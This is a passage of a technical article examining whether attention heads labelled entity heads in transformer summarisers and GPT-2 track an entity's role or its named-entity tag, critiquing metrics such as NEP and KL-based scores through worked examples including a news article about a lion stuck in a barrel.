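# Whether attention heads specialised for named entities track entity role or surface category

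## Attention heads, named entities and the question

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that carry information from one position in a text to another. Researchers have labelled some of them entity heads because much of their attention falls on the names of people, places and organisations. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, found that one such head in a news summarisation model attended to the word "lion" in an article with almost no names. The question is whether such a head responds to names themselves or to the things an article is about, which in the news usually have names.

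### How a head works

A transformer breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer adds to these vectors. Several attention heads work in parallel in each layer. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), has eight heads in each attention layer, and the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has twelve in each of its twelve layers.

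Take one head and one position $i$, with vector $x_i$. The head does five things.

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$. The result is the query, $q_i$.
2. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ at every position it can attend to by a second learned matrix, $W_K$. The results are the keys, $k_j$.
3. It scores each position by the dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of those two vectors (64 in the original model). A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights from position $i$ sum to 1.
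4. It multiplies each $x_j$ by a third matrix, $W_V$, to get the values $v_j$, and adds these up in proportion to the attention weights.
5. It multiplies that sum by an output matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the vector at position $i$.

Vaswani and colleagues write steps 3 and 4 for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

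The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep training from stalling. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Without the division, long vectors would therefore produce large scores, which push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny.

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, "lion", "barrel" and "the", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every score would leave the weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A large weight on "lion" therefore means that its key matched the query better than the other keys in the article did, not that the match was good in absolute terms. This will matter for an article with few names in it.

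*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that these steps can be separated into two halves. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and it consists of the query and key matrices, which only act together, as the product $W_Q^T W_K$. The OV circuit determines what the head copies from the attended position and writes to the output, and it consists of the value and output matrices, which also act together, as $W_O W_V$. One could study the OV circuits alone by recording all the attention weights in one run of a model and holding them fixed in a second run.

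Attention weights therefore show only what the QK circuit does, so two heads could attend to the same name and write different things. Many heads simply copy. In one single-layer model, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of 12 heads had OV circuits that mostly raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. In somewhat larger models, they also saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. If such a head attended to "Angela Merkel", it might pass on little more than "female, singular".

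In the first layer of a model, the vector at "lion" holds only the token and its position. By the second layer, it also holds whatever the first layer's heads wrote there, so the key a later head computes can depend on the surrounding text, such as whether this lion is the subject of most of the sentences or is mentioned in the headline. Without this context, a head could hardly tell a protagonist from a bystander. But because heads add this context, the vector at a position may not represent the word at that position, a limitation that Baan and colleagues acknowledge for their heatmaps.

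### Self-attention and cross-attention

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, while in cross-attention the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. The original transformer has an encoder, which processes a source text, and a decoder, which generates a new text one token at a time. The decoder's cross-attention heads take their queries from the text generated so far and their keys and values from the encoder's output, so every position in the new text can draw on every position in the source. The decoder also has self-attention heads, but a mask stops them from attending to later positions.

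The summarisation model has this two-part design. Its encoder processes the article, and its decoder writes the summary. Baan and colleagues describe entity heads in the decoder's cross-attention, but they detected no specialisation for named entities in the encoder's self-attention, where most heads favoured neighbouring words. The weight on "lion" therefore measures how much a head draws on that article word while the model writes a summary. The keys come from the top of the encoder, after four layers of processing, so even a head in the decoder's first layer receives information about each word's context. The query depends on the summary so far, so a weight on "lion" may depend as much on the information needed to produce the next summary word as on any lasting property of the lion.

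GPT-2 has no encoder, and Elhage and colleagues note that the same is true of many modern language models. All of GPT-2's heads are self-attention heads, and each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, extracted the sentences that drew the strongest attention from each head in GPT-2 small, and found that some heads favoured people, places and dates. Entity heads therefore also occur outside summarisation models. A GPT-2 head could still use names differently from a cross-attention head in a summariser, since it helps predict the next word of a running text rather than produce a summary.

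### What a tagger marks

To classify an attention head as an entity head, researchers need to know which tokens are names, and they usually find these with a named-entity tagger. This program tags each word in a text to show whether it belongs to a proper name and, if so, what type of name.

The usual four types are person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. Competitions for named-entity taggers used them in 2002 (Tjong Kim Sang, *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task*) and 2003 (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*). In the 2003 paper's sample sentence, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", "U.N." is tagged as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a location. Every other word is tagged O, for outside, including "official", even though it refers to Ekeus. The miscellaneous type covers names that fit nowhere else, from adjectives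 like "Italian" to events like the 1000 Lakes Rally. Baan and colleagues used a tagger with the same four types from the FLAIR software library.

"The lion" gets no tag because, like "official", it isn't a name, but it does pick out a particular animal. Linguists distinguish being a name from picking out a particular thing, and so does the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Entities* (2008), a manual for human annotators. Under its rules, a text can mention the same person by name ("Joe Smith"), by a common noun ("the guy wearing a blue shirt") or by a pronoun ("he"). A separate label, "specific", covers any mention of a particular, unique thing, whether or not the writer or the reader knows its name. In a match report, "the striker" would be a specific mention by common noun. If the striker is called Del Bosque, a four-type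 tagger marks "Del Bosque" but not "the striker", although the reader takes both to be the same man.

The line between name and description is partly a matter of convention. For organisations that could go either way, the same manual decides by counting words: "ministry of health" has three and counts as a name, while "health ministry" has two and counts as a description, though the institution and its part in the story are the same. Schemes also differ on animals. The Consortium limits persons to humans and leaves "Morris the cat" untagged, so even a named lion would get no tag. CRETA's *Entity annotations*, a set of annotated texts from the University of Stuttgart, extends the person type to animals and things that act like humans, which would include the lion of a fable. Taggers also make plain mistakes. In the 2003 competition, the best of sixteen systems scored 88.76 out of 100 on English,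 on a measure that combines the share of its tags that were right with the share of names it found.

### What the head might be tracking

A tagger marks a token's surface category, which is whether the token belongs to a proper name and, if so, what type. An entity's role is the part it plays in the text or the task, whether or not it is named. "Role" can mean several things, but the example for now is the protagonist of a news story.

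On the category reading, the head's QK circuit matches keys that mark a token as a proper name. On the role reading, it matches keys that mark a token as what the story is about, and the head attends to names because most protagonists in the news have them. Baan and colleagues lean towards the role reading when they write that lions "fulfil a similar role" to named entities. The two readings make the same predictions for most articles, but differ on unnamed protagonists and on names that hardly matter to the story.

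| Token | Tagger's mark | Category reading predicts | Role reading predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the protagonist | Name | High weight | High weight |
| Common noun for an unnamed protagonist ("lion") | None | No more than other common nouns | High weight |
| Name of little importance (a town mentioned once) | Name | High weight | Low weight |
| Common noun of little importance ("fence") | None | Low weight | Low weight |

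The second row doesn't settle the lion's case in favour of role, because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1 even where there is hardly a name to attend to. A head that matched only names would still have to put its weight somewhere. Some models have a default position for it. In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found that on average 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, apparently by default when nothing else was relevant. If a head has no such default, its weight goes to whichever key matches best, and in an article about a lion that could be "lion". A fairer test of the category reading compares "lion" with the other common nouns in the same article, and with the few names in it. If the names get little weight while "lion" gets a lot, that is evidence against the category reading.

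The head's QK circuit might match another property that names often have, such as rarity or repetition, rather than entity role or surface category. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of heads with known functions, lists one kind that favours the rarest tokens in a text and another that favours tokens that occur more than once. Many surnames are rare, and a protagonist's name tends to recur, so either kind could look like an entity head on news articles. The second kind would also attend to "lion" in a story that repeats the word.

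Heads may also track how useful a name is for predicting the next word. Vig and Belinkov describe a head in GPT-2's last layer that attends from a comma back to the place name just before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia". They think it helps the model predict the state or country that comes next. Counting tags would classify this as a location head, but it attends to locations only where a comma follows and another place name is likely.

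A head can also do more than one thing. Vig and Belinkov report that most heads in GPT-2 small captured several kinds of pattern, so one head might respond to names in one article and to something else in the next. The question of whether such a head tracks role or category has no single answer, and researchers could at most establish how much each property contributes on a given set of texts.

### Testing for effects on the output

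All three possibilities concern where a head attends, not whether its attention affects what the model writes. To test that, researchers have to intervene in the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the two standard tools for doing so.

Ablation removes a head's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Activation patching runs the model on one text while replacing some of its internal values with values saved from a run on another text. Both methods measure how the model's output changes as a result.

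Ablation removes everything a head carries, whereas patching can isolate a single difference. To find the parts of a model that handle a landmark's identity, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest saving values from "The Louvre is in" and inserting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". Both prompts are in English and state where a landmark is, so any shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" must come from the change of landmark. Baan and colleagues used neither method on their entity heads. They left it to future work to test whether changing what a head attends to changes the summary.

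## How tag-based metrics score a head

Researchers usually identify an entity head by measuring how much of its attention falls on names. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run a tagger over a text to find the names.
2. Match the tagger's words to the model's tokens, so that every token of a name carries a tag.
3. Run the model on the text and add up the attention that each token receives from the head.
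4. Add up the totals for the tagged tokens and compare the result with a baseline, such as the share that names would get if the head spread its attention evenly.

Baan and colleagues did this for their summarisation model, and Vig and Belinkov did something similar for GPT-2 small.

### Named-entity proportion

A cross-attention head in a summariser produces a new set of attention weights for every token of the summary. Let $\alpha_{t,j}$ be the weight that the head gives to article token $j$ while the model produces summary token $t$, and let $T$ be the length of the summary. The average attention on token $j$ is

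$$a_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{t,j}$$

and these averages sum to 1 over the article. The named-entity proportion, or NEP, is the part that falls on the set $E$ of tagged tokens:

$$\text{NEP} = \sum_{j \in E} a_j$$

Baan and colleagues calculated NEP for 1,000 news articles and averaged the results for each head. About a tenth of the tokens in the articles belonged to names, so a head with no preference would score about 0.1.

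The highest average NEP that Baan and colleagues report for any head is 0.27. In an invented article of 100 tokens, 10 of them tagged as names, a head with that score gives names 2.7 times their baseline share of attention. Each tagged token receives 0.027 on average and each untagged token 0.73/90, or about 0.008, so a name gets 3.3 times as much attention per token as the rest of the text. But 73% of the head's attention still falls on tokens outside names, so the label "entity head" can describe a clear preference for names without describing where most of the attention goes.

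NEP also averages over the whole summary, so very different heads can get the same score. A head would score 0.27 if it gave names 27% of its attention at every step, or if it gave them 90% at three steps out of ten, perhaps just before the model writes a name, and none at the other seven. Distinguishing these heads requires the attention weights at each step.

An article without tags scores 0 wherever the head attends, even if all its attention is on the protagonist. Baan and colleagues point out that such articles lower a head's average. Excluding them would remove the stories about unnamed protagonists, where the role and category readings make different predictions.

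Averaging over articles hides exceptions. If a head scores 0.30 on nine articles and 0 on a tenth, its average is 0.27, which looks like a slightly weaker version of the same preference. The standard deviation, which Baan and colleagues also report, doesn't reveal the exception either. It is 0.09 in this example, and would also be 0.09 if five articles scored 0.18 and five 0.36. To find exceptions, one has to look at the scores of individual articles, and then at what the head attends to in the unusual ones.

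### Comparing the mix of tags

Baan and colleagues also used a measure that covers all parts of speech at once. A second tagger gives every token one of 12 tags, such as noun, verb or punctuation. Let $p(c)$ be the share of the article's tokens with tag $c$, and let $q(c)$ be the share of the head's attention that falls on those tokens. POS-KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

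$$\text{POS-KL} = \sum_{c} q(c)\,\ln\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Baan and colleagues describe the measure in words and don't state which distribution comes first. The order used here keeps the result finite even if a head gives some tag no attention.

POS-KL measures how unusual a head's mix of tags is, but not which tags it favours. Suppose an article consists of 30% nouns, 10% punctuation and 60% other words. A head that gives these 50%, 10% and 40% of its attention has a POS-KL of 0.09. A head that avoids nouns, giving the three groups 10%, 10% and 80%, scores 0.12. Interpreting the score also requires knowing which tags gained attention, and Baan and colleagues list the most attended tag for each head.

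POS-KL can't distinguish "Merkel" from "lion" because the 12-tag scheme uses a single tag for common and proper nouns. A head could move all its attention from one word to the other without changing its score.

One could run the same comparison over entity types. Let $r(e)$ be the share of an article's tagged tokens that have type $e$ (person, location, organisation or miscellaneous), and let $s(e)$ be the share of the head's attention on tagged tokens that falls on that type:

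$$s(e) = \frac{\sum_{j \in E_e} a_j}{\text{NEP}} \qquad\qquad \text{NE-KL} = \sum_{e} s(e)\,\ln\frac{s(e)}{r(e)}$$

where $E_e$ is the set of tokens with type $e$. The division by NEP is the problem, because it removes all information about how much attention names receive in total.

Suppose half of the tagged tokens in an article are persons and half are locations, and a head puts 1% of its attention on names, all of it on persons. Then $s$ is 1 for persons and 0 for locations, and NE-KL is $\ln(1/0.5)$, or 0.69 nats, even though 99% of the head's attention goes to untagged tokens. The table compares this head with two others on the invented 100-token article, now with five tagged tokens of each type.

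| Invented head | NEP | Attention per name token, relative to other tokens | NE-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its attention evenly | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 27% on names, split evenly between persons and locations | 0.27 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 1% on names, all on persons | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

Ranked by NE-KL, the head that pays almost no attention to names comes first, and the head that attends more to names ties with one that has no preference. The problem is milder in real heads. In the first of the two models that Baan and colleagues trained, the heads with the highest NE-KL, 0.21 to 0.22, have an NEP of only 0.10 to 0.15. Baan and colleagues concluded that NEP was the better way to find specialised heads. NE-KL is still useful for checking whether a head with a high NEP attends more to one type of name than to others.

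### Parts of speech in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov measured the share of a head's attention that goes to each part of speech, over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Let $\alpha_{i,j}(x)$ be the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in sentence $x$. In total, token $j$ receives

$$R_j(x) = \sum_{i \ge j} \alpha_{i,j}(x)$$

where the sum starts at $j$ because GPT-2's tokens can't attend to later ones. If $G_x$ is the set of tokens in sentence $x$ that have the tag in question, the tag's share is

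$$P(\text{tag}) = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{j \in G_x} R_j(x)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{j} R_j(x)}$$

The closest tag to a named entity in this scheme is the proper noun, but the two don't always match. In "University of Amsterdam", a named-entity tagger marks all three words, while a part-of-speech tagger labels "of" as a preposition. "Italian" can be both a miscellaneous entity and an adjective.

$P(\text{tag})$ also pools all the sentences before dividing, whereas NEP divides within each article and then averages the results. When $P(\text{tag})$ is computed for proper nouns, a sentence without any therefore adds only to the denominator, and a long sentence counts for more than a short one.

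Vig and Belinkov also use a different baseline, comparing each head with the average over all heads. One head in layer 9, for example, gives nouns 43% of its attention, against an average of 21%. For 13 of the 16 tags, they found at least one head that gave the tag more than twice the average. This comparison picks out unusual heads, but it would miss a preference that all heads share. A simple count of tokens would also be an imperfect baseline in GPT-2, because earlier tokens can receive attention from more positions. In a sentence of 30 tokens, the second can receive attention from 29 positions and the last only from itself. If names tend to come early in a sentence, even a head that spreads its attention evenly would give them a larger share of its attention than their share of the tokens.

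The five heads that most target proper nouns are all in the last three of GPT-2's twelve layers, whereas the five that most target determiners, such as "the", are in the first four. Vig and Belinkov suggest that deep heads may focus on named entities because recognising them takes more context. That would fit the role and category readings equally well, since a thing's part in a text depends on context, and one often needs context to tell whether "Washington" is a person or a place.

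The evidence that some heads "detected entities", rather than proper nouns in general, comes from example sentences that Vig and Belinkov extracted. For each head, they ranked 100,000 sentences by the largest single attention weight in each. The top-ranked sentences show what a head does when its attention is most concentrated, which may differ from its usual behaviour.

Even among these examples, most heads captured several patterns, and a recent count suggests that mixed heads are normal in larger models too. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open language model, into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous few tokens. It left out attention to a default token. For the median head, the largest operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. That share depends on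 how finely the operations are divided, but a label naming only one would leave out most of what such a head does.

### Attention to the first token

Vig and Belinkov excluded the attention that goes to the first token by default, which they call null attention. It makes up 57% of attention, and more than 97% for some heads. Later work calls such a token an attention sink.

The first token is a natural sink in a model like GPT-2 because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later position can attend to it, while its own vector never takes in information from other tokens. The sink can be elsewhere in other designs. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, a Google language model in which tokens can attend in both directions, went to a special token that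 separates passages. An even spread would have given these tokens about 1/64 of the attention, since a typical text of 128 tokens contains two of them.

Clark and colleagues also found evidence that attention to the separator token does little. In a head where direct objects attend to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator, possibly because the head's function didn't apply to them. The researchers then estimated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's predictions. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, changing it had very little effect. They suggest that the token serves as a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing. Whether this is true of attention sinks in general is disputed. *BOS Summary* (2026), a review of the research, also cites work arguing that sinks hold global information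 that shapes a model's output.

Excluding the sink can change whether a head gets a label. For example, a head might give 97% of its attention to the first token, 2% to proper nouns and 1% to everything else. The share for proper nouns is 0.02 with the first token included, which makes the head look indifferent to them, but 0.67 without it, which makes the head look specialised. The higher figure shows how the head divides its attention among the remaining tokens, but not that they receive only 3% of the total.

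Sinks also occur in cross-attention, the kind of attention that Baan and colleagues scored. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, examined NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, on 1,000 English sentences translated into four African languages. Special tokens, chiefly the one that marks the end of the source sentence, took 78–87% of all cross-attention, and ordinary words only 9–17%. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share of ordinary words at 30–35%, so the exact size is uncertain.)

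They recommend filtering out such tokens before any analysis. If $m_j$ is 1 for an ordinary word and 0 for a special token, a language tag or punctuation, the filtered weight on token $j$ is

$$a_j^{*} = \frac{a_j\,m_j}{\sum_k a_k\,m_k}$$

Mutisya and Mugane exclude the sink and rescale the remaining attention at each output step, so every step counts equally. Vig and Belinkov drop the first token but pool the remaining attention across positions, so positions that attend mostly to the first token count for little. Suppose one position gives 90% of its attention to the sink and 10% to a name, and another gives 100% to ordinary words that aren't names. Rescaling each position first gives names 50% of the attention on average. Pooling gives them 0.1 out of 1.1, or 9%.

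A sink as large as the one in NLLB-200 would make NEP almost useless, because a head with 83% or more of its attention on untagged special tokens could not score above 0.17 even if all the rest went to names. Baan and colleagues describe no filter, but some of their heads average more than 0.2 and none averages less than 0.09, so their summariser probably had no sink of that size. The problem remains for anyone repeating the measurement on a current model. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an attempt to give a model a separate, learned sink, but the first token still drew substantial attention in several heads.

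### Errors in tags and tokens

Random tagger errors have little effect on the ratio of NEP to the baseline. Suppose the tagger misses 2 of the 10 name tokens in the invented article, and the head gives all ten the same attention. NEP falls from 0.27 to 0.216 and the baseline falls from 0.10 to 0.08, so the ratio is still 2.7. Systematic errors do more harm, because a tagger that regularly misses one kind of name, or a scheme that excludes named animals, makes a head that attends to those names look less specialised than it is.

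Capital letters are one source of systematic error. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, a follow-up to the first study, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) recovered the articles' original capitals before tagging, because taggers rely on them. The tagger and the model may therefore process different versions of the text. If the model's version was in lower case, its heads could only have recognised names from the words themselves and their context.

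Word pieces complicate scoring further, because GPT-2 divides "Marietta" into "Mar", "iet" and "ta", while a tagger treats it as one word. Vig and Belinkov gave the word's tag to all of its pieces. Clark and colleagues instead converted the attention weights to whole words by summing the attention to a word's pieces and averaging the attention from them. About 8% of the words in their data were split into several pieces.

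Both methods give a name the same total for attention from any one position, but they need different baselines. Suppose a text has 100 words, 10 of them names, and the model splits each name into three pieces and leaves the other words whole. The text then has 120 tokens, 30 of them from names. A head that spreads its attention evenly over tokens gives names 25%. Comparing that with their 10% share of the words suggests a preference of 2.5 to 1, although the head has none. Rare names are especially likely to be split into several pieces, so this mistake would tend to make heads look specialised for entities when they are not.

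NEP also pools four types of name, which can hide a preference for one of them. Suppose 2 of the 10 name tokens in the invented article are locations, and a head gives each of these five times as much attention as any other token. Its NEP is 18/108, or 0.17, not far above the baseline. The locations alone get 10/108, or 0.09, against a baseline of 0.02. A separate score for each type, with its own baseline, would clearly show the preference.

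### Total share and attention per token

Researchers still measure the share of attention that goes to each class of token. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, did so for a model that chooses between named options, but found that a head's attention to the names was unrelated to its effect on the choice. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ColdDDI*, used such shares to label individual heads.

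Liang and colleagues trained language models to predict whether two drugs interact. The prompt for each pair contained instructions, the drugs' names, text encodings of their molecular structure, and entries from a knowledge graph (KG), a database that links drugs to things such as the enzymes that break them down. They then measured how each of the 512 heads in a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, divided its attention among these kinds of token. They counted only attention from the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Three heads in layer 7 gave 51–60% of this attention to KG entries, and the researchers call them KG heads. They call three heads in deeper layers name heads.

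| Head | Label in the paper | Attention to KG entries | Attention to drug names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, head 3 | KG head | 60.1% | 12.5% |
| Layer 14, head 21 | Name head | 18.7% | 70.4% |
| Layer 13, head 5 | Name head | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Layer 10, head 23 | Name head | 21.9% | 17.1% |

The last of these heads gives more attention to KG entries than to names. Liang and colleagues justify the label with a different baseline, the model before fine-tuning, in which names received about 2% of attention. The rise to 17.1% is large, but it doesn't show that the head attends more to names than to other tokens.

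Liang and colleagues compared attention per token, using only the middle part of the prompt to rule out effects of position. A token in a drug's name received 4.6 times as much attention as a token in the instructions, while a token in a KG entry received 0.6 times as much. They conclude that KG entries get a large total share because there are so many of them. They give one ratio for each kind of token and none for individual heads, so their results don't show whether the three KG heads favour a typical KG token or merely attend to a long stretch of text.

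The head in layer 10 may be correctly labelled after all. If a prompt had 10 name tokens and 300 KG tokens, the head's 17.1% on names would average 1.7% per token, more than 20 times the 0.07% average from its 21.9% on KG tokens. It would then count as a KG head by total share but as a name head by attention per token. A total score for "lion" could mislead in the same way, because the zoo article repeats the word more than a dozen times and the total could be large even if each mention received little attention.

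## The summarisation study and its article about lions

The lion example comes from a paper that Baan and colleagues presented at a workshop in June 2019. They wanted to know whether attention weights could help people understand how a summariser arrives at its summaries, which would be easier if its heads attended to recognisable things. In November, they published a follow-up in which they scored the heads again and tested the summariser without them.

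### The model and its articles

Both papers examine a summariser that writes new sentences rather than only selecting existing ones. Its encoder and decoder have four layers each, with eight heads per layer, so there are 32 cross-attention heads that could be entity heads. The articles come from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs about 312,000 news stories with summaries. Articles average 781 tokens and summaries average 56.

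The researchers cut every article to 400 words, about half the average length. News stories tend to introduce their main actors early and by full name, so the cut probably makes it harder to tell a preference for names from a preference for main actors.

The summariser can also copy words from the article. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, the follow-up, mentions a copy head in the top layer of the decoder, and *Multi-stage Pretraining for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) describes how such a head works. At each step, the model combines a probability distribution over its vocabulary with the copy head's attention weights over the article:

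$$P(w) = p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1-p_{\text{gen}})\sum_{j:\,x_j = w}\alpha_j$$

Here $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the weight that the model gives to its vocabulary rather than to copying, $\alpha_j$ is the copy head's attention to position $j$, and the sum covers every position where the word $w$ occurs. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.4 and the copy head gives all the mentions of "lion" 0.5 in total, copying alone adds 0.3 to the probability that the next word is "lion". For this one head, attention to a word directly raises the probability that the model writes it. Baan and colleagues don't say which head is the copy head, so it could be one of the heads that look specialised for names.

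### Did the model see capital letters?

The summariser probably received its articles in lower case. It was the first of the two models that Baan and colleagues analysed, and it came ready-made from OpenNMT, an open-source toolkit for translation and summarisation. OpenNMT's recipe for such models, *Summarization CNN/DM*, uses the data preparation of See, Liu and Manning, whose script, *cnn dailymail*, converts every story to lower case. According to a comment in the code of Hugging Face's *cnn dailymail* (2020), a later release of the dataset, the original script did this, but the newer version keeps the capitals.

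Neither paper states explicitly whether the models received text with capitals. The published heatmaps print the articles with capitals, but Baan and colleagues had to recover the original capitals for their taggers, which suggests that the model's input lacked them.

Even without capitals, a head could have learned individual names or that names seldom follow "the". Unfamiliar words may have provided another cue. OpenNMT's basic configuration has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and models with a limited vocabulary usually replace every word outside it with a single "unknown" symbol. If the summariser had the same limit, it may have received "Dierenrijk", the name of the lion's zoo, only as that symbol.

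None of these cues would lead a head to "lion", which is a common word and usually follows "a" or "the" in the zoo article. A head that relied on them could attend to "lion" only because the article contained few better matches.

### Attention summed over a whole summary

The heatmaps show attention summed over every step of writing the summary, and NEP uses the same totals. This matters because Baan and colleagues saw several decoder heads that attend to the place in the article where the word being written, or the one just written, appears. In the follow-up, they counted at least five decoder heads whose largest weight fell on the current word or one of its neighbours at 70% or more of steps.

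A head could look like an entity head on most news articles even if its QK circuit matched nothing specific to names. For example, a head might always attend to the word the model is about to write, assuming that the word occurs in the article. Over a whole summary, its heatmap would highlight the article words that the summary reuses, and its NEP would equal the share of names in the summary. If 12 of the summary's 56 tokens were names, the head would score 0.21, about twice the baseline. It would also highlight "lion" in the zoo article, because any sensible summary has to mention the lion.

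A head of this kind should also highlight the words around the names, since models of this type copy long passages. Gehrmann, Deng and Rush, who designed the summariser's architecture, report in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (2018) that over 50% of the tokens their baseline model copied were in runs of more than ten, compared with 10% in the human-written summaries. A head that followed such a run through the zoo article would highlight "stuck" and "barrel" as well as "lion". If a heatmap highlights only the animals, the head either isn't following the output or follows it only for certain words.

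Baan and colleagues generated summaries with a penalty against repeated attention to the same source word, like the one in OpenNMT's recipe. The penalty could limit how much attention a single position collects, but "lion" or "lions" appears in at least 17 positions in the zoo article.

### The published heatmaps

Across the two papers, Baan and colleagues published seven heatmaps of heads that they regarded as specialised for names or places. They link the location head to the highest NEP in the first model, but don't give layer and head numbers for the others. The heatmaps may therefore show several different heads, so we can't combine them to describe how a single head behaves.

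The first heatmap shows the location head's attention on an article about a nuclear agreement with Iran. A tagger classifies countries as locations, but in this article they are also the main actors. Iran denies having a weapons programme, and the United States and its allies might respond to one. The head's attention to these names is therefore equally consistent with tracking category and with tracking role.

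The follow-up shows a location head applied to an article about a survey of pests in Britain, which calls Birmingham the country's rat capital. Here too, the article is about the places, since the survey ranks them. The article also mentions rats, mice, cockroaches and bed bugs, but Baan and colleagues describe the head as focusing on locations. If this was the head that later highlighted the lions, it doesn't respond to animals in general.

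Another head focused on football teams in a report about Roma, an Italian club that had to close part of its stadium after its supporters displayed an offensive banner. The report also names several people, including the club's president and the dead fan whose mother the banner insulted, so a focus on names in general wouldn't explain why the teams stood out. The head may have focused on organisations, or it may have tracked the protagonist, which is the club. Repetition could also explain the pattern, since "Roma" appears nine times and "Napoli", the opposing team, seven times, while the mother's surname appears twice.

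The Antarctica heatmap is harder to reconcile with a preference for protagonists. The article is about Icefin, a robot that filmed the sea floor under the Ross Ice Shelf, but the head focused on Antarctica, which is only the setting. A preference for locations explains this better, but it doesn't explain why the head focused on Antarctica rather than Europa, a moon of Jupiter that the article names four times as a place where the robot's technology might one day help search for life.

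The expected pattern was missing from two heatmaps. One shows an article about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong, where a head that had seemed to focus on names did not do so. In one respect this is a better test than the article about lions, because there were plenty of names available, including Hong Kong itself, the Tsim Sha Tsui district and Jenny, whose name is on the cookies. But Baan and colleagues don't discuss what the head attended to instead. If it was "cookies", the head did much the same thing as in the article about lions, where a common noun also names the subject of the story. Baan and colleagues would then have counted the same pattern as a failure in one article and as a form of specialisation in the other.

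The other exception is an article about attacks on African migrants in South Africa. It mentions the country repeatedly, but the researchers found no interpretable pattern in the head's attention. They suggest that such cases may arise because people see patterns in heatmaps that don't generalise, or because the model sometimes fails to produce its usual attention, just as it sometimes writes a poor summary.

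They also warn that researchers tend to pick heatmaps that look good. They selected their own examples too, though these include failures, so the ratio of five recognisable patterns to two exceptions does not show how often each occurs.

### What Baan and colleagues claim about the lions

The zoo article describes a lion that got its head stuck in a feeding barrel. Baan and colleagues say that a head specialised for named entities highlighted the lions, that its NEP on this article was low, and that lions play a similar role to named entities. They conclude that NEP "might not always fully capture a specialization", which is a claim about the metric. They don't claim to have shown that the head responds to an entity's role, and they did no experiment to test this.

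The evidence is one heatmap of one article, which the researchers interpreted by eye. They don't report the weight on "lion" or the head's exact NEP, and the follow-up doesn't mention the example.

A low NEP was almost inevitable because the article contains only two names, "the Netherlands" and "Dierenrijk". If the tagger marks one token for each, names make up 2 of about 400 tokens, or 0.5%. Even a head that gave each of these tokens ten times as much attention as any other would have an NEP of only 20/418, or about 0.05. The low score therefore doesn't show that the head ignored the names.

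The article also contains a useful comparison that the researchers don't discuss. One lion has its head in the barrel, while two others chase after it. An attention head that tracks the protagonist should give more attention to "the lion" when it means the trapped one than to "the other lions". It should also attend to "the animal", which refers to the trapped lion in several sentences. If the attention head gave all three lions the same attention, it would be responding to the word or the topic rather than to the protagonist. Baan and colleagues write that the head attends to "lions" in one place and to "animals" in another, but they don't distinguish the trapped lion from the others.

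Omroep Brabant's *Leeuw Henk van Dierenrijk Nuenen met hoofd vast in voederton*, a Dutch regional broadcaster's report on what appears to be the same incident, calls the lion Henk. Neither the English report by the news agency UPI (2015) nor the article in the dataset names him. If the dataset article had used "Henk" and the head had attended to it, the head would have had a higher NEP under a tagger that accepts animals' names.

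### What the appendix scores add

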